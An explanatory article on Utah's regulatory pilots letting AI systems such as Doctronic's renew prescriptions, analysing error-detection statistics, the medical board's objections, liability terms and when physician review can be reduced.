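The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case from information its AI had collected, so they could easily miss anything it hadn't asked about. The state has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the same agreement could occur if the AI and the physicians overlooked the same things.

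Doctronic's evidence from before the launch came from urgent care visits rather than prescription renewals. In the company's study of 500 visits, its AI and the clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases. An urgent care visit usually deals with a new complaint, while the main question in a renewal is whether anything has changed since the last prescription.

### What 250 or 1,000 patients can reveal

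The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about three months. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at most. A clean record of this size can prove little about rare harm, as the rule of three shows. The table also gives a phase's chance of including at least one serious error if the true rate were one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 patients.

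| | Patients | Highest rate compatible with no serious errors | Chance of an error at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of an error at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | 250 | 1.2% | 22% | 2.5% |
| Phase two | 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% | 10% |
| Both | 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% | 12% |

Phase one could therefore reveal that an AI makes a serious error with one patient in 50, but would probably miss an error rate of one in 1,000. If the rate were one in 10,000, there would most likely be no serious errors in either phase.

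These figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share $q$, the upper bound after $n$ patients without a detected error rises to about

$$\frac{3}{qn}$$

With $q$ at one half, phase one can rule out only rates above 2.4%. Harm that appears later is even easier to miss, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes it "becomes aware" of, which isn't the same as following every patient.

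The average also covers very different drugs. The approved list had about 190, including vitamin C and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one drug, there would be fewer than two patients per drug on average. If ten of those patients took apixaban and all ten renewals were sound, the true rate of serious errors with apixaban could still be as high as 26%.

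Changes to the AI weaken the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" so that it escalates fewer cases. This would help patients who don't need a physician, but the tuned AI may also fail to escalate some who do. The count of clean cases would therefore have to restart after the change.

Phase three would eventually cover more patients than the first two phases, but with a delay. If reviewers read a random share $s$ of renewals, an average of $1/s$ dangerous renewals go out by the time reviewers read a dangerous one, including that one. The average is 10 if they read 10% of renewals and 20 if they read 5%. Doctronic also plans to flag risky cases automatically, but this would help only with the kinds of risk its software can recognize.

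### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter listing the names of 11 members, the board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after patients could already use the system. It argued that every refill involves a clinical decision, because the doctor has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. A patient who keeps renewing without this reassessment could stay on the wrong drug for years.

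The state refused the next day. In Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They offered to review the data with the board and reserved the right to change or cancel the pilot. They complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. ABC News and others date the board's letter to March, but both the letter and the state's reply give April 20.

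The reply was reasonable about phase one, when physicians still decide, but weaker on the board's main objection, which was to letting AI authorize refills at all. Excluding the board also made the safeguards harder to trust. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the five people overseeing the program were AI specialists and none was a doctor.

But the board compared the AI with a careful doctor, and patients don't always get one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, notes that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or of the last quantity dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. It also cites a 2023 estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults had no primary care provider. Without the AI,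 these adults may run out of medicine.

The same memorandum deals with the AI's most obvious disadvantage. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not their lab results or why a doctor stopped a drug. The office decided against requiring full medical records. Instead, it said Doctronic should recommend that patients share their records or have a free video appointment, and should note the reason if they decline.

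The office argued that full records would add little safety because the approved list already excludes drugs that need routine lab tests. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which names metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as one for which recent kidney results matter. The memorandum also proposes requiring lab results for apixaban and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

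The office responded to some of the criticism. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and asking about signs of bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. It also wanted patients on these drugs to see a physician at about 90 days. According to the later slides, the state removed one drug, tightened the rules on records and started outside validation. The board now has a working group that advises the office.

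### Who answers for a bad renewal?

Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves some parts of the responsibility argument in place and removes others. Doctronic must log how its AI reaches a decision, so someone can question the decision. But the state agreed not to discipline Doctronic for letting its AI authorize renewals, or a physician for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided. This partly protects the physician from becoming a moral crumple zone. The state can still end the agreement at any time, which is the nearest equivalent to revoking a license.

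Patients kept the right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of \$200 or six months of fees. At \$4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above \$200. We don't know whether a court would have upheld these terms. In May, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, and the slides list updated terms among the changes. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for the AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which makes it more likely that an injured patient would be paid.

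Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and federal law is less settled. The FDA's exemption for software that supports a clinician doesn't seem to cover software that makes a decision without one. ABC News reports that some experts think the pilot needs FDA oversight, and that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought permission. Becker's Hospital Review reports that early in the pilot, the FDA said the issue was outside its purview.

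Another answer is to license the AI itself. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI systems that prescribe should have to meet standards comparable to those for doctors. Lawmakers in states including Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Regulators could revoke a license, but licensing wouldn't provide compensation for harm unless it also required insurance.

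### Acne, pelvic therapy and more refills

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. The most significant is Nolla Health's, because its AI can write first-time prescriptions, while Doctronic's can only continue prescriptions that a human prescriber started. Nolla's AI scores the severity of a patient's acne from photos taken at five angles and chooses a cream or other topical treatment from a short list.

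Nolla also has clearer conditions for reducing review. According to Holland & Knight, two physicians check each prescription at first. In the next phase, the AI sends prescriptions directly to pharmacists, and physicians review all of them afterward. In the last phase, physicians review at least 10%. To advance, the AI must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a reason to send an unsuitable patient to a physician immediately. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure but sets no passing score. If Doctronic had to meet Nolla's 95%, it would fail on the 91% figure and pass on the 97%, so the result would depend on how the state counts agreement.

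The requirement that the AI miss no hard stops is strict, but meeting it proves little if few patients have one. If only 20 patients did and the AI caught them all, it could still be missing 14% of such patients in the long run.

The second pilot, August AI, renews prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Its initial list has about 148 drugs, and it will begin with the lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13, a Salt Lake City news station. The state gave this pilot clearer liability terms, better access to medical records and an outside evaluator, all of which critics had found lacking in the first pilot. The third pilot, Expect Fitness, uses questionnaires to assign diagnoses and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Physical therapists review the plans at first.

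Each new pilot lasts 12 months, and a company must notify the state before it starts, so some of the three may not have been treating patients when they were announced in October. Doctronic's 12 months ended in late October, but one extension of up to a year was possible. Holland & Knight reports no results from the new pilots in its November 2 summary. Asked which decisions AI should never make, Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's Department of Commerce, said that nobody knows yet. She added, "I do know that we always want to have a human involved somewhere," a condition that even a doctor who reads one renewal in 20 would meet.

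### Which tasks need less review?

Reviewing every case has a price for each error it catches. If a review costs $c$, a serious error occurs with probability $p$ and the reviewer catches it with probability $q$, the average cost per serious error caught is

$$\frac{c}{p\,q}$$

Suppose each review costs \$10 in physician time and catches half of the serious errors. If one renewal in 1,000 contains such an error, catching one costs \$20,000. If only one in 10,000 does, it costs \$200,000. That may be worth spending to prevent a fatal bleed but not a rash, and the physician could instead use the time to see patients who are waiting for care. Counting the sound renewals that reviewers wrongly block would make review look worse.

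**The task is narrow.** An AI that chooses among a few acne creams can go wrong in fewer ways than one that answers any medical question, and testers can check it on every treatment it offers. Doctronic's list of drugs was too broad for a single error rate to mean much. It would be safer to reduce review for one group of drugs at a time, starting with those least likely to do harm.

**The patient is stable.** Someone who has taken the same blood pressure pill for five years without trouble is more likely to do well on another 90 days of it than someone whose kidneys have started to fail. But the AI has to know which kind of patient it is dealing with, so missing records are a serious problem.

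**Someone can undo a mistake in time.** A physician who reviews a 90-day renewal the next day can stop it after the patient has taken about one day's pills. Review after the fact is therefore far more useful for renewals than for a headache that could be a brain bleed. It also helps if the patient can notice the problem. Someone using an acne cream can usually tell when it irritates their skin, but someone taking chlorthalidone may not feel their potassium falling until it is dangerously low.

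**The patient can easily reach a human.** Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist knows that an AI wrote the renewal. The human has to respond quickly, because refusing a renewal isn't always the safe choice. A patient who runs out of apixaban while waiting for a physician has a higher risk of a stroke.
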